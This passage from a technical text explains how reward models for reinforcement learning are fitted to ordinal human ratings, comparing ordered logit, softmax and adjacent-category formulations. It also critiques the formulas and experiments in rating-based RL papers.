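A regression model that had learned these ratings perfectly would output the middle column. Between rewards of −0.5 and 2.5, its output would be almost a linear function of the ordered model's reward. Near the top of the scale, the same increase in reward would raise the output only about a fifth as much. Training on the regression output therefore rewards a policy less for turning a very good response into an excellent one.

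### How one label moves the reward

Training changes the reward to make the observed labels more probable. To see how hard each label pushes, write a = t(k) − r and b = t(k−1) − r. Writing out both logistic functions as fractions shows that

σ(a) − σ(b) = σ(a) × σ(−b) × (1 − exp(b − a)).

The last factor depends only on the distance between the two thresholds, because r cancels in b − a. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so differentiating the logarithm with respect to r gives

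d log P(label = k) / dr = σ(t(k−1) − r) − (1 − σ(t(k) − r))
= P(label below k) − P(label above k).

A label therefore pushes the reward up if the model expected something lower and down if it expected something higher. In the example with reward 0.4, the pushes are:

| Observed label | Push on the reward |
|---|---|
| very bad | −0.92 |
| bad | −0.63 |
| ok | −0.07 |
| good | +0.54 |
| very good | +0.89 |

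The gradient from a single label with respect to the reward never exceeds 1 in magnitude. If many raters label the response and their labels match the predicted frequencies, the gradients cancel and the reward doesn't change.

A middle label stops changing the reward when the labels below and above it are equally probable, which happens when the reward is halfway between the label's two thresholds. A single "ok" therefore moves the reward towards 0.25, and a single "good" moves it towards 1.75, from either side.

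Unlike a middle label, an end label pushes the reward in the same direction at every value. No label lies above "very good", so its upward push equals the probability of a lower label, σ(2.5 − r). This is 0.50 at a reward of 2.5, 0.08 at 5 and 0.0006 at 10. The push shrinks but never reaches zero, so a response with only "very good" labels has no finite best reward. "Very bad" pushes the reward down in the same way. With squared error, by contrast, a top rating of 5 pushes the output down if the model already outputs 6.

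A single middle label is enough to stop a response's reward from rising without limit. With one "ok" and one "very good", the labels' opposing effects cancel out at a reward of about 1.94. If a response has only one label, lower ratings of similar responses have to limit its reward. They may not do so if the network is large enough to memorise its training set, so developers then need to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

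### What the labels cannot determine

The probabilities depend only on the differences t(k) − r. Adding 10 to every reward and every threshold changes no prediction, so no amount of data can determine the zero point. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified". As Jackman describes it, an algorithm looking for the best values would move endlessly among equally good ones. Researchers usually solve this by setting one threshold to zero or removing the constant term from the reward.

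It makes sense to set zero on the reward scale at a threshold with a useful meaning. If zero is the threshold between "ok" and "good", a positive reward means that more than half of raters would call the response good or better. Because all prompts share the same thresholds, shifting the rewards for one prompt alone would change the predictions. Unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, these rewards are therefore comparable across prompts, provided raters apply the same standards to a recipe as to a legal summary.

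The unit of reward is arbitrary too. If the noise has scale s, the cumulative probability is σ((t(k) − r) / s), which stays the same when the rewards, the thresholds and s are all doubled. The ordered logit sets s to 1, so its unit depends on rater noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If a second group of raters applies the same standards with half the noise, its labels produce rewards twice as far apart. A KL coefficient β that suited the first reward model would then be too weak for the second.

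Analysts can instead fix two thresholds and estimate the noise. Jackman describes a study of US Senate votes on the minimum wage in which the competing proposals put the thresholds at $3.025 and $3.10 an hour, so the model's estimates were in dollars. Words such as "good" have no such unit, so fixing two thresholds for a rating scale is only a convention.

Without noise in the ratings, the data no longer determine the unit of the reward scale. Suppose a model places the reward of every training response strictly inside the interval for its label. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 then makes every label more probable, so the loss keeps falling as the numbers grow. Middle labels cannot prevent this, because their thresholds move outward with the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for graded comparisons and add a penalty on the squared thresholds to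 stop the growth. The same argument applies to single ratings.

### The proportional-odds assumption

In the ordered logit, the odds of a label above category k are

P(label > k) / P(label ≤ k) = exp(r − t(k)).

Under the proportional-odds assumption, raising the reward by 1 multiplies these odds by the same factor, about 2.7, at every threshold. In the five-category example, increasing the reward from 0.4 to 1.4 raises the probability of "good" or better from 0.35 to 0.60, and that of "very good" from 0.11 to 0.25. The probabilities rise by different amounts even though both odds grow by the same factor.

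Christensen's example uses 72 ratings of the bitterness of wine, which nine judges gave on a scale from 1 to 5. Leaving the juice in contact with the grape skins raised the underlying bitterness by 1.53, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 4.6 at each threshold. When he estimated a separate shift for each of the four thresholds, he got 1.62, 1.51, 1.67 and 1.05, and the fit hardly improved. With so few ratings, however, he could have detected only a large difference between the shifts. In the model with a single shift, the estimated thresholds were −1.34, 1.25, 3.47 and 5.01, so the middle categories had widths of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.5. Regression would have assumed these widths were equal, though the estimates are uncertain too.

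For a neural reward model, the assumption means that one number determines the whole label distribution, so two responses with the same expected rating must also have the same spread. If half of raters call a joke "very bad" and half call it "very good", the best-fitting reward under the example's thresholds is 0.25. The model gives those two labels a combined probability of 0.19, when the true figure is 1.

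Williams (2008) says in *Ordinal regression models* that real data often violate the assumption. He also warns that unequal noise can have far more serious consequences in ordered models than in ordinary regression. Switching from regression to an ordered logit therefore removes the assumption of equal spacing but makes it more important to model the noise correctly.

Analysts can relax the model in two main ways. The first is to give each threshold its own shift, as in the wine test, so that a feature such as polish can matter between "good" and "very good" but not between "very bad" and "bad". This has a serious drawback for reward learning, because a response no longer has a single reward. Bürkner and Vuorre also point out that the shifted thresholds can cross and produce negative probabilities. The second is to let the noise scale vary between responses, which keeps a single reward for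 each response and can represent some of the extra spread in the joke's ratings. Bürkner and Vuorre recommend this whenever unequal spread is plausible, which they think it usually is.

### Keeping the thresholds in order

If training pushes t(2) below t(1), the probability of category 2 becomes negative and the loss is undefined. As two neighbouring thresholds meet, the factor 1 − exp(b − a) shrinks to zero and the loss for any label between them grows without limit, which discourages crossing. But optimisers move in finite steps, so a large step can still move one threshold past the other.

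A common solution is to learn the gaps instead of the thresholds:

t(1) = α(1), and t(k) = t(k−1) + exp(α(k)) for every later threshold.

The thresholds stay in order whatever values the parameters α take, because an exponential is always positive. Afsharrad and colleagues use this form so that ordinary gradient training can update rewards and thresholds together. Christensen avoids it in his statistics software. He keeps the original thresholds and halves any step that would put them out of order, which in his experience converges faster.

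His method suits models in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Pratt and Burridge showed independently in 1981 that the log-likelihood of these models is concave, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The log-likelihood of a neural reward model is not guaranteed to be concave, so its starting values matter more. Christensen starts with thresholds that make all categories equally likely at a reward of zero, which for five categories gives −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. When ratings are unevenly distributed, starting from the observed frequencies is better. If 10% of labels are "very bad", the first threshold can start at log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2.

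Rare categories cause trouble with any method. If nobody chooses "bad", the estimated gap between its two thresholds shrinks towards zero. Developers can merge such a category with a neighbour or force all gaps to be equal. Equal gaps leave only a starting point and one gap size to estimate. They bring back the even spacing that regression assumes, but the model still accounts for the floor and ceiling of the scale.

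Computing the probabilities by direct subtraction can also fail. In the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, σ(18.5) and σ(20) both round to exactly 1, so their difference becomes zero and the logarithm fails. The true difference is about 7 in a billion. Adding the logarithms of σ(a), σ(−b) and 1 − exp(b − a) gives the correct logarithm of σ(a) − σ(b).

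## Softmax models of ordered ratings

Most machine learning systems produce category probabilities with softmax instead of the ordered logit's thresholds. Softmax ignores the order of the categories, so developers who want the order to matter have to compute all the category scores from one reward or change the training targets.

### A free score for each category

The simplest design leaves the order out. A classification head is a small layer that converts the network's internal state h, a long list of numbers, into K scores:

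s(k) = w(k) · h + c(k).

Here w(k) · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with separate weights for each category, and c(k) is a constant. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the resulting probabilities and the raters' labels.

A language model can supply the scores without a new layer. A developer puts the response into a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and looks up the probability that the next token (piece of text) is "1", "2" and so on. Dividing each of the five probabilities by their sum excludes the probability given to other tokens. Unless someone has trained the model on human ratings, the results describe how a text of this kind would probably continue, and may not match how often raters would choose each label.

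A softmax with a free score for each category can represent any label distribution, including one the ordered logit cannot fit, such as when half of raters call a joke "very bad" and half call it "very good". But this softmax has no single reward, so it does not determine whether the divisive joke is better or worse than one that everybody rates "ok". To compare them, developers need a further rule, such as averaging the category numbers weighted by their probabilities.

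The training loss also does not depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the chosen label. Suppose a rater chooses "very good" and two models each gave that label a probability of 0.1. If one model gave the remaining 0.9 to "good" and the other gave it to "very bad", both have a loss of 2.30. With enough ratings this does no harm, because the true label distribution still minimizes the average loss. With few ratings, the model has to learn from the data that "good" is closer to "very good" than to "very bad".

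*A Novel Variational Autoencoder with Applications to Generative Modelling* (2018) makes the stronger criticism that a standard softmax classifier fails when the features of all classes point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude, as one would expect of ordered ratings. This is true only of a softmax without constant terms. With a single positive feature x and three categories with scores 0, x − 1 and 2x − 3, the lowest category has the highest score when x is below 1, the middle one when x is between 1 and 2, and the top one when x is above 2. Without the constant terms, the category with the largest weight would have the highest score at every positive x.

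Ignoring order also seems to do little harm in practice, at least for simple models. *Geometric Losses for Distributional Learning* (2019) compared a softmax with built-in distances between classes to a plain softmax, using linear models on standard ordinal datasets. The softmax with distances predicted the exact category slightly less often, but its errors were slightly smaller on average.

### Scores that rise with the reward

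The three scores in that example are all straight lines in x, with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. Replacing x with a learned reward r gives the adjacent-category model:

s(k) = a(k) × r − c(k), with a(1) < a(2) < … < a(K).

Subtracting neighbouring scores gives the log odds of each category against the one below:

log(p(k) / p(k−1)) = (a(k) − a(k−1)) × (r − b(k)).

The crossing point b(k) = (c(k) − c(k−1)) / (a(k) − a(k−1)) is the reward at which categories k and k−1 are equally probable. Category k is more probable than category k−1 at higher rewards and less probable at lower ones.

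Ordered slopes make higher categories more likely as the reward rises. Differentiating the logarithm of the softmax probability gives

d log p(k) / dr = a(k) − (p(1)a(1) + p(2)a(2) + … + p(K)a(K)).

The term in brackets is the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. A category therefore gains probability when its slope is above the average and loses it when its slope is below. Wherever the scale is split, the categories above the split have a higher average slope than the whole list, so together they gain probability and the categories below lose the same amount. A higher reward therefore raises the probability of "good or better", "ok or better" and every other upper part of the scale.

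David Andrich's rating scale model, which he published in 1978 for questionnaires, sets the slopes to consecutive whole numbers. The log odds between neighbours are then simply r − b(k). With crossing points of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, it gives:

| Reward | very bad | bad | ok | good | very good | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 3.87 |
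| 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 4.48 |

In this model the average slope is the expected rating (apart from a constant if the slopes start at 0), so each label pushes the reward by the label's number minus the expected rating. For a response with reward 1, a "very good" label pushes the reward up by 5 − 3.87 = 1.13. When several raters judge one response, the best-fitting reward is the one whose expected rating equals their average rating. This reward depends on the labels only through their average, which gives some justification for averaging category numbers. But it is a curved function of the average, so equal differences in average rating do not correspond to equal differences in reward.

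J. A. Anderson's 1984 stereotype model estimates the slopes from the data. Suppose the estimates are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.2. Raising the reward by 1 then multiplies the odds of "good" against "ok" by 2.7, but those of "very good" against "good" by only 1.2. This would suggest that raters hardly distinguish the top two categories by quality, and that some people use the stronger word more often. Doubling all the slopes and halving all the rewards changes no prediction, so analysts also have to set the scale by convention, usually by fixing the lowest and highest slopes. The estimated slopes can also be in the wrong order unless developers learn the gaps between them as exponentials, as they do for thresholds in the ordered logit.

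The stereotype model is a classification head in which the weights w(k) for all categories must be multiples of one shared set of weights. A single number therefore determines all the probabilities, so the model has a reward, with the same limits on the spread of ratings as in the ordered logit. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers and five categories, the restriction also replaces 20,480 weights with 4,096 plus the slopes, though this saving is trivial beside the size of a language model.

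### A rating formula from robot learning

White and colleagues used a different-looking formula to learn from ratings of simulated robots. Their reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the return is the sum of those scores, with later moments counting slightly less. They rescale the returns so that the lowest in the set of rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled return R. Boundaries B(0) = 0, B(1), …, B(n) = 1 divide this range into n classes, numbered from 0, and are placed so that each class holds as many clips as the rater put in it. The score of class i is

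−k × (R − B(i)) × (R − B(i+1)),

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here k is a fixed constant, not a category number. A larger k means less noise in the ratings.

The score is positive inside the class's own interval and negative outside it. It is also a quadratic in R, which hides how simple the model is. Multiplying out the brackets gives

−kR² + k(B(i) + B(i+1))R − kB(i)B(i+1).

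The term −kR² is the same for every class. Softmax probabilities do not change when every score shifts by the same amount, so this term cancels. The rest is a straight line in R, with slope k(B(i) + B(i+1)). Since the boundaries are in order, so are the slopes. Subtracting the score of class i−1 from that of class i leaves

log(Q(i) / Q(i−1)) = k × (B(i+1) − B(i−1)) × (R − B(i)),

where Q(i) is the probability of class i. The formula is therefore an adjacent-category model whose crossing points are the boundaries. With classes of equal width it is Andrich's model in different units. With unequal widths it is a stereotype model in which the boundaries also fix the slopes. Two wide neighbouring classes have a sharp transition between them and two narrow ones a gradual transition, although nothing about human raters suggests that this should be so.

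The derivation confirms that a category is the most probable one when R lies between its two boundaries, which is one of the properties White and colleagues wanted. The model also treats unused categories oddly. If the rater never chooses some middle category, its two boundaries coincide. An ordered logit would then give that category zero probability, because its interval has no width. In this model, its score at the shared boundary is 0, equal to the scores of both neighbours, so it gets about a third of the probability there.

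### Where each rating is most probable

White and colleagues also state that each class reaches its highest probability at the midpoint of its interval, and that the probability falls steadily on either side. Their appendix illustrates this with five equal classes and k = 30. The same settings give these probabilities for the lowest three classes:

| Return R | very bad | bad | ok |
|---|---|---|---|
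| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The claim that a class is most probable at its midpoint fails for both end classes. "Very bad" has its midpoint at a return of 0.1 but is more probable at 0. By symmetry, "very good" has a probability of 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.9 and 0.92 at a return of 1.

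The mistake comes from looking only at the softmax numerator. As R falls from 0.1 to 0, the exponentiated score of "very bad" falls from 1.35 to 1.00, but the sum over all five classes falls faster, from 1.77 to 1.09, because the higher classes' exponentiated scores shrink proportionally more. A class gains probability as R rises only when its midpoint is above the probability-weighted average of all the midpoints. The lowest class has the lowest midpoint, so it never gains.

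The claim holds roughly for middle classes. "Ok" peaks at its midpoint of 0.5, by symmetry, and "bad" peaks at about 0.298 instead of 0.3. This accuracy depends on k being large. At k = 1, only "ok" still peaks at its midpoint. "Bad" has a probability of 0.24 at a return of 0 and 0.22 at its own midpoint, so it too peaks at the bottom of the scale. A "bad" label then pushes the return towards 0, as a "very bad" label does, but about half as strongly when R is 0.3.

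Kharyal and colleagues repeat the midpoint claim and argue from it that the loss gathers the returns of all clips in a class around the midpoint, erasing real differences between them. Their proof puts the lowest loss for a clip at the midpoint or at either boundary, but the loss is steep at a boundary. With five equal classes and k = 30, for example, the loss for a "very bad" clip changes at a rate of 6.8 per unit of return at the boundary of 0.2, and its minimum is at 0.

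Their conclusion still partly holds after the correction. For fixed boundaries, each label has one return that fits it best, so a reward function that puts every clip in the right interval need not minimise the loss. The ordered logit has the same property, since a single middle label moves the reward towards the point halfway between its thresholds. This happens in both models because they treat one label as evidence about an unknown reward, and labels on similar clips can counteract the effect.

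### Variants of the formula

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing the score with −k(R − m(i))², where m(i) is the midpoint of class i, which they describe as a more direct measure of distance from the middle of the class. As before, expanding the square produces a term −kR² that cancels, and the remaining slope, 2k × m(i), equals k(B(i) + B(i+1)). The constants differ by k/4 times the squared width of the class. If all classes have the same width, that difference cancels too, and the two formulas give the same probabilities.

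When classes have unequal widths, this variant makes neighbouring classes equally probable halfway between their midpoints instead of at their boundary. It therefore loses the only property of the original model that holds for every class. For example, if two classes run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, their midpoints are 0.1 and 0.6, so they are equally probable at a return of 0.35. A clip with a return of 0.3 lies in the upper interval, but the model assigns the lower rating a higher probability.

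The same paper tested values of k from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots, using ratings generated by a program, and advises choosing k near 1. The evidence for that advice is weak. k = 1 gave the highest average score in four of six settings with the original formula and in two of six with the new one. On the Walker robot with six categories, the original formula's scores ranged only from 912 to 931 across all tested values of k.

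Setting k = 1 also limits the probabilities the model can assign, which Rose and colleagues do not discuss. Because R stays between 0 and 1, the log odds between two equal classes stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither label can have a probability above 0.62. With six equal classes, the best clip in the set gets "top category" with a probability of only 0.22. Raters would surely agree more than that on an obviously excellent clip. At k = 1 the formula can still work as a training loss, since it raises R for highly rated clips and lowers it for poorly rated ones, but its probabilities are not credible estimates of what raters would say.

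Yuan and colleagues include ratings among the feedback types of their Uni-RLHF platform and present the formula as that of White and colleagues. In the appendix, however, the equation has neither the minus sign nor k. Leaving out k amounts to setting it to 1. Leaving out the sign is far more serious, because it reverses every log odds:

log(Q(i) / Q(i−1)) = −(B(i+1) − B(i−1)) × (R − B(i)).

A higher return now makes lower ratings more likely. With five equal classes, a return of 0 gives "very good" a probability of 0.31 and "very bad" 0.14. A reward model trained on this loss would learn to give low returns to clips that people liked, and a policy trained on that model would learn the behaviour they disliked. Each class is also the least probable one when the return is inside its own interval, and no return makes the middle rating, "ok", the most probable label.

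The omission is probably a misprint, and code that follows the original formula would be unaffected. Anyone implementing the method from the Uni-RLHF equation should restore the sign and check that the top category's probability rises with the return. The formula is still in use. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on it with ratings from AI models that judge images of the behaviour.

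### Targets that spread over neighbouring categories

Another way to bring in the order is to keep the free scores and change what the model learns to predict. Ordinary training puts a target of 1 on the rater's category y and 0 on the others. A distance-based target gives some of that probability to nearby categories:

q(i) = exp(−β × d(i, y)) / (exp(−β × d(1, y)) + … + exp(−β × d(K, y))),

where d(i, y) is a chosen distance between categories and β controls how sharply the target concentrates on y. This is itself a softmax. *Learning Interclass Relations for Image Classification* (2020) gives the general form without β, and *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) uses the absolute difference between category numbers. For the label "good", the fourth of five, that distance produces these targets:

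| β | very bad | bad | ok | good | very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

With this method, a model's loss is smaller when it confuses "good" with "very good" than when it confuses "good" with "very bad". The method is appealing largely because it requires no change to the network.

The distance brings back the assumption about spacing that ordered models are meant to avoid. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (2021), for example, classifies parts of an image by how suitable they are for a robot to drive on: impossible, possible or preferable. It uses the squared difference between the logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 as the distance, so that "possible" lies closer to "preferable" than to "impossible". With β = 1, a "possible" label then becomes a target of 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34 across the three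 levels, in that order. There is a good reason for this spacing on driveable ground, since hitting an obstacle is worse than taking a second-best path, but a developer would usually have to guess the size of the gap between "good" and "very good".

*Making Better Mistakes* (2019), which applies such targets to related classes of images, suggests that the spread can represent the uncertainty of a labeller who confuses similar classes. This makes sense when each item has one correct class and the dataset contains only that class. But human ratings already contain the raters' uncertainty, because each label is a draw from a distribution, so blurring the labels adds more noise. If every rater calls a response "good", a model trained with β = 1 learns to predict "good" with a probability of 0.52, not 1.

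When several people have rated each item, their answers are a better source for the spread. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025), which grades damage to the vocal folds, sets the target for each category to the share of annotators who rated the image above it. If two people rate an item "ok" and three rate it "good", the target for "above ok" is 0.6. The method still uses the order of the categories, but it does not need an invented distance between them.

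Distance-based targets are closely related to the adjacent-category model. If the distance is squared and a continuous reward r replaces the observed label y, the score of category i is −β(r − i)². The r² term cancels, and the log odds of category i against the one below are 2β(r − i + 1/2). This is Andrich's model with evenly spaced crossing points. The formula then describes how labels arise from a reward, so it can be fitted to the raw ratings without smoothing them first.

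### Comparison with the ordered logit

The ordered logit and the adjacent-category model often describe the same ratings almost equally well. In the example above, Andrich's model gives "good" a probability of 0.42 and "very good" a probability of 0.26 at a reward of 1. An ordered logit with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 gives them probabilities of 0.46 and 0.27 at a reward of 2. A developer would need a lot of data to distinguish the two models, so fit alone is rarely a reason to prefer one.

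Ordered logit and adjacent-category models differ more clearly when developers merge categories. In an ordered logit, merging "good" and "very good" only removes the threshold between them, and the other thresholds, the rewards and their unit keep their meaning. An adjacent-category model no longer holds exactly after the merger. In the example, raising the reward from 0 to 1 increases the log odds of the merged category against "ok" by 1.27, and raising it from 1 to 2 increases them by 1.50. These increases would have to be equal in an adjacent-category model, so fitting one to the merged labels gives somewhat different rewards.

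For the same reason, the unit of reward in Andrich's model depends on the number of categories. With two categories, Andrich's model and the ordered logit both reduce to ordinary logistic regression and give the same rewards. With five, the rewards from Andrich's model in the example are about half as large as those from the ordered logit. A policy trained on them with the same KL coefficient β would stay closer to its starting model, simply because the rating scale had more categories. The ordered logit is the better choice when developers may merge sparse categories later, or want to combine datasets that divide the same quality scale into different numbers of categories.

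The ordered logit's parameters are also easier to explain. Each threshold is the reward at which half of raters choose a category above it. A crossing point concerns only two neighbouring categories, and it can move because raters avoid one category's label. If few raters ever choose "ok", the crossing point between "bad" and "ok" can end up above the one between "ok" and "good", and then "ok" is not the most probable label at any reward. Andrich treats such disorder as a sign that the categories do not work as successive levels of quality, but it may only mean that people avoid a bland word. The ordered logit represents the same data with a narrow interval for "ok".

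Softmax models are easier to fit. Their probabilities are positive whatever the order of the crossing points, so developers need no special parameters to keep the points in order, and standard software computes the loss reliably. Afsharrad and colleagues quote Rennie and Srebro, who observed in 2005 that even evaluating an ordered logit's likelihood is not straightforward, although working with logarithms removes most of the difficulty. If the slopes are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the log-likelihood of an adjacent-category model is concave, as it is for the ordered logit. Estimating the slopes, as Anderson's model does, removes that guarantee because each slope multiplies the reward.

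Careless labels affect the reward more in Andrich's model than in the ordered logit. For a response with a very high reward, a mistaken "good" pushes the reward down by about 1 in both models, but a mistaken "very bad" pushes it down by about 4 in Andrich's model and about 1 in the ordered logit. Having many mistaken labels is therefore another reason to choose the ordered logit. A free softmax suits projects that need an accurate label distribution for each response and can choose a reward rule afterwards.

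## Learning a reward function from rated behaviour

A rating formula computes label probabilities from a reward and category boundaries, but a developer knows neither at the start of training, when the policy is still bad at the task. White and colleagues introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, which learns both from a person's ratings of short clips of the policy's behaviour. The policy learns from the reward at the same time.

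### The training loop

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the software cuts out short segments, 50 time steps long in White and colleagues' experiments. The rater gives each segment a category.
2. The reward model scores every time step, and the software adds up the scores to get the segment's return.
3. The software rescales the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It places boundaries between the categories so that the predicted class sizes match the rater's.
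5. The rating formula gives each segment its label probabilities, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy with the rater's labels.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's score for each time step. The improved policy produces new segments, and the loop starts again.

A rating covers the whole segment, so it does not show which of the 50 steps were good. The reward model can learn this only from many segments that share some kinds of step and differ in others.

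The rescaling leaves the reward's unit and offset undetermined. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the rescaled returns, and if all segments have the same length, neither does adding the same constant to every step's score. That constant can still affect the policy. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive constant adds reward for every extra second upright, while a negative one subtracts it and so encourages falling early.

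### Matching the boundaries to the counts

Suppose a person has rated ten segments, five as "bad", three as "ok" and two as "good". The table sorts the segments by the return the current reward model predicts.

| Segment | Predicted return | Rescaled return | Human rating | Predicted class | Loss (k = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.00 | bad | bad | 0.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.05 | bad | bad | 0.00 |
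| C | 5 | 0.15 | ok | bad | 5.24 |
| D | 6 | 0.20 | bad | bad | 0.02 |
| E | 8 | 0.30 | bad | bad | 0.16 |
| F | 11 | 0.45 | bad | ok | 1.91 |
| G | 13 | 0.55 | ok | ok | 0.03 |
| H | 16 | 0.70 | good | ok | 1.63 |
| I | 19 | 0.85 | ok | good | 1.63 |
| J | 22 | 1.00 | good | good | 0.01 |

Since the rater called five segments "bad", the first boundary goes halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at (0.30 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.375. Eight segments are "ok" or worse, so the second boundary goes halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.775. The class sizes now match the rater's, but four of the ten segments are in the wrong class. Minimising the cross-entropy loss will correct these by raising the returns of C and H and lowering those of F and I. C accounts for half of the total loss of 10.62.

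People differ in how generously they rate, so White and colleagues adapt the boundaries between rating categories to each person by matching the number of clips in each category to that person's rating counts. But five "bad" ratings out of ten could come from a harsh rater or from a poor set of clips, and this method sets the same boundaries in both cases.

Even when the class sizes are matched, the label probabilities may not add up to them. With k = 30, the ten rows of probabilities add up to almost exactly 5 "bad", 3 "ok" and 2 "good". With k = 1, the value Rose and colleagues recommend, they add up to 3.5, 3.6 and 2.9. A softmax model that estimated its constants by maximum likelihood would match the observed counts.

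### Outliers, empty classes and imbalance

Because the highest normalised return is always 1, one extreme prediction pushes the others close together. If segment J had a predicted return of 202 instead of 22, the other nine would lie between 0 and 0.085. The boundaries would move to 0.0375 and 0.0775, so the predicted classes would stay the same, but the formula would barely distinguish between these nine segments. The worst segment would get a probability of 0.50 for "bad" and 0.46 for "ok".

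The outlier also lowers the total loss in this example, from 10.62 to 7.93, because vague predictions produce a smaller loss than confident wrong ones. A reward model that still orders the clips badly can therefore reduce its loss by giving one well-rated clip a very large return. Once the predicted order agrees with the ratings, an outlier increases the loss instead.

Categories that the rater never uses cause a different problem. The formula still gives an unused middle category some probability, and an unused top category even more. If the top category is unused, its lower boundary must be 1, and the clip with the highest return then gets equal probabilities, about one half each, for the top two categories.

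Imbalanced ratings often leave some classes empty. Early in training almost every clip is bad, and *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* describes how whole training batches can then contain a single category. The ratings in such a batch don't distinguish better clips from worse ones, but the rescaling still puts one clip at 1, and the loss pushes the rest towards 0. In the paper's example of a robot arm opening a drawer, the reward model came to predict the most common rating for every clip.

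Its method, ERL-VLM, draws every training batch from all the categories and gives rare ones more weight. It also replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which for one label equals 2 × (1 − the predicted probability of that label). This limits how much a wrong label can harm training. In the ten-segment example, the gradient of the loss with respect to segment C's rescaled return is about 1% as large as under cross-entropy.

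Neither change treats a label as a draw from a distribution. The average absolute error is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label, so the model no longer learns how raters' opinions vary. Extra weight on rare categories makes the model overestimate how often raters choose them.

Using the absolute error gave the largest improvement over White and colleagues' method on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. Balanced batches and weights helped mainly on two of the tasks. Gemini, an AI model, provided the ratings, so the results mostly concern a machine's labelling errors.

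### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues first compared learning from ratings with learning from comparisons, using simulated raters that always labelled according to the true score. Both methods got 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on the harder Quadruped, with ten runs per setting. The researchers trained several reward models and collected labels for the segments on which the models disagreed most.

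More categories helped on Walker and hurt on Quadruped, so ratings beat comparisons on Walker when there were five or six categories and on Quadruped when there were two or three. White and colleagues suspect that evenly spaced thresholds caused the decline on Quadruped. Empty categories are another possible cause, since they become more likely as the number of categories rises, but testing this would require the number of clips in each category. A developer without access to the true score would have to guess a suitable number of categories. The labels also contained no errors, unlike the labels people would give.

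In the human study, 14 participants taught Cheetah or Swimmer, and policies trained on their ratings performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on their comparisons. Participants had a fixed amount of time rather than a fixed number of labels, so the result partly reflects that rating is faster than comparing.

One Cheetah policy trained on ratings finished with a score below −10, while most others finished above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants did not understand the task. They also plot the best three participants for each method, and ratings consistently do better in that plot, but this is weak evidence because the plot selects participants by the outcome it compares. Ratings also did better when one of the researchers gave the feedback, but that test had only one run per method and robot.

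The other six participants taught Hopper a backflip, for which no score exists. White and colleagues published videos of the best policy from each method and judged that the one trained on ratings came closer to the backflip they wanted. They do not mention using blind judges.

With only two categories, as in this study, the log odds of "good" against "bad" are k × (R − B), where R is the rescaled return and B is the single boundary. This is ordinary logistic regression with a threshold that depends on the counts. The study supports asking people for absolute judgements, but it did not test the method with more than two categories.

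### Follow-ups in 2025

Members of the same group published three follow-ups in 2025. In one, Rose and colleagues tested the constant k, an alternative formula, the rating thresholds and five standard neural network settings, with all ratings generated by a program. They chose two hidden layers, the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0005, 5% dropout (randomly switching off that share of the network's units during training) and an arctangent activation function. Changing the activation function alone raised the score on Cheetah with two categories from 130 to almost 300.

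These gains are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings on the same three robots they used for the final comparison. Unreported differences between the tests also seem to matter more than the settings under study. For example, Walker with two categories scored 923 in the test of k, but 564 without dropout in the test of dropout.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, changed the policy update but kept the reward learning unchanged. Their method, which they first called RbRL 2.0, summarises the segments in each category with a multivariate normal distribution, does the same for the current policy's behaviour, and pushes the policy away from every category except the top one. The push is strongest for the lowest category and roughly halves with each step up.

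The printed equations don't match this description. The update subtracts the KL divergences from a quantity that it maximises, which would make the policy more like the low-rated segments. The formula for the divergence also has the wrong sign on the distance between the two averages. The two errors cancel for the average behaviour, which still moves away from the low-rated segments, but the spread of behaviour moves towards theirs. Implementations should therefore follow the verbal description. Even then, a KL divergence has no upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing its objective by moving further from the low-rated behaviour without getting better.

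The method beat the original in 22 of 24 combinations of robot and number of categories, with ten runs each. Many of the differences are within the noise, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five categories, is unreliable because its score of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the one for Walker with four categories, which suggests a copying error. The paper does not specify whether people or a program supplied the ratings.

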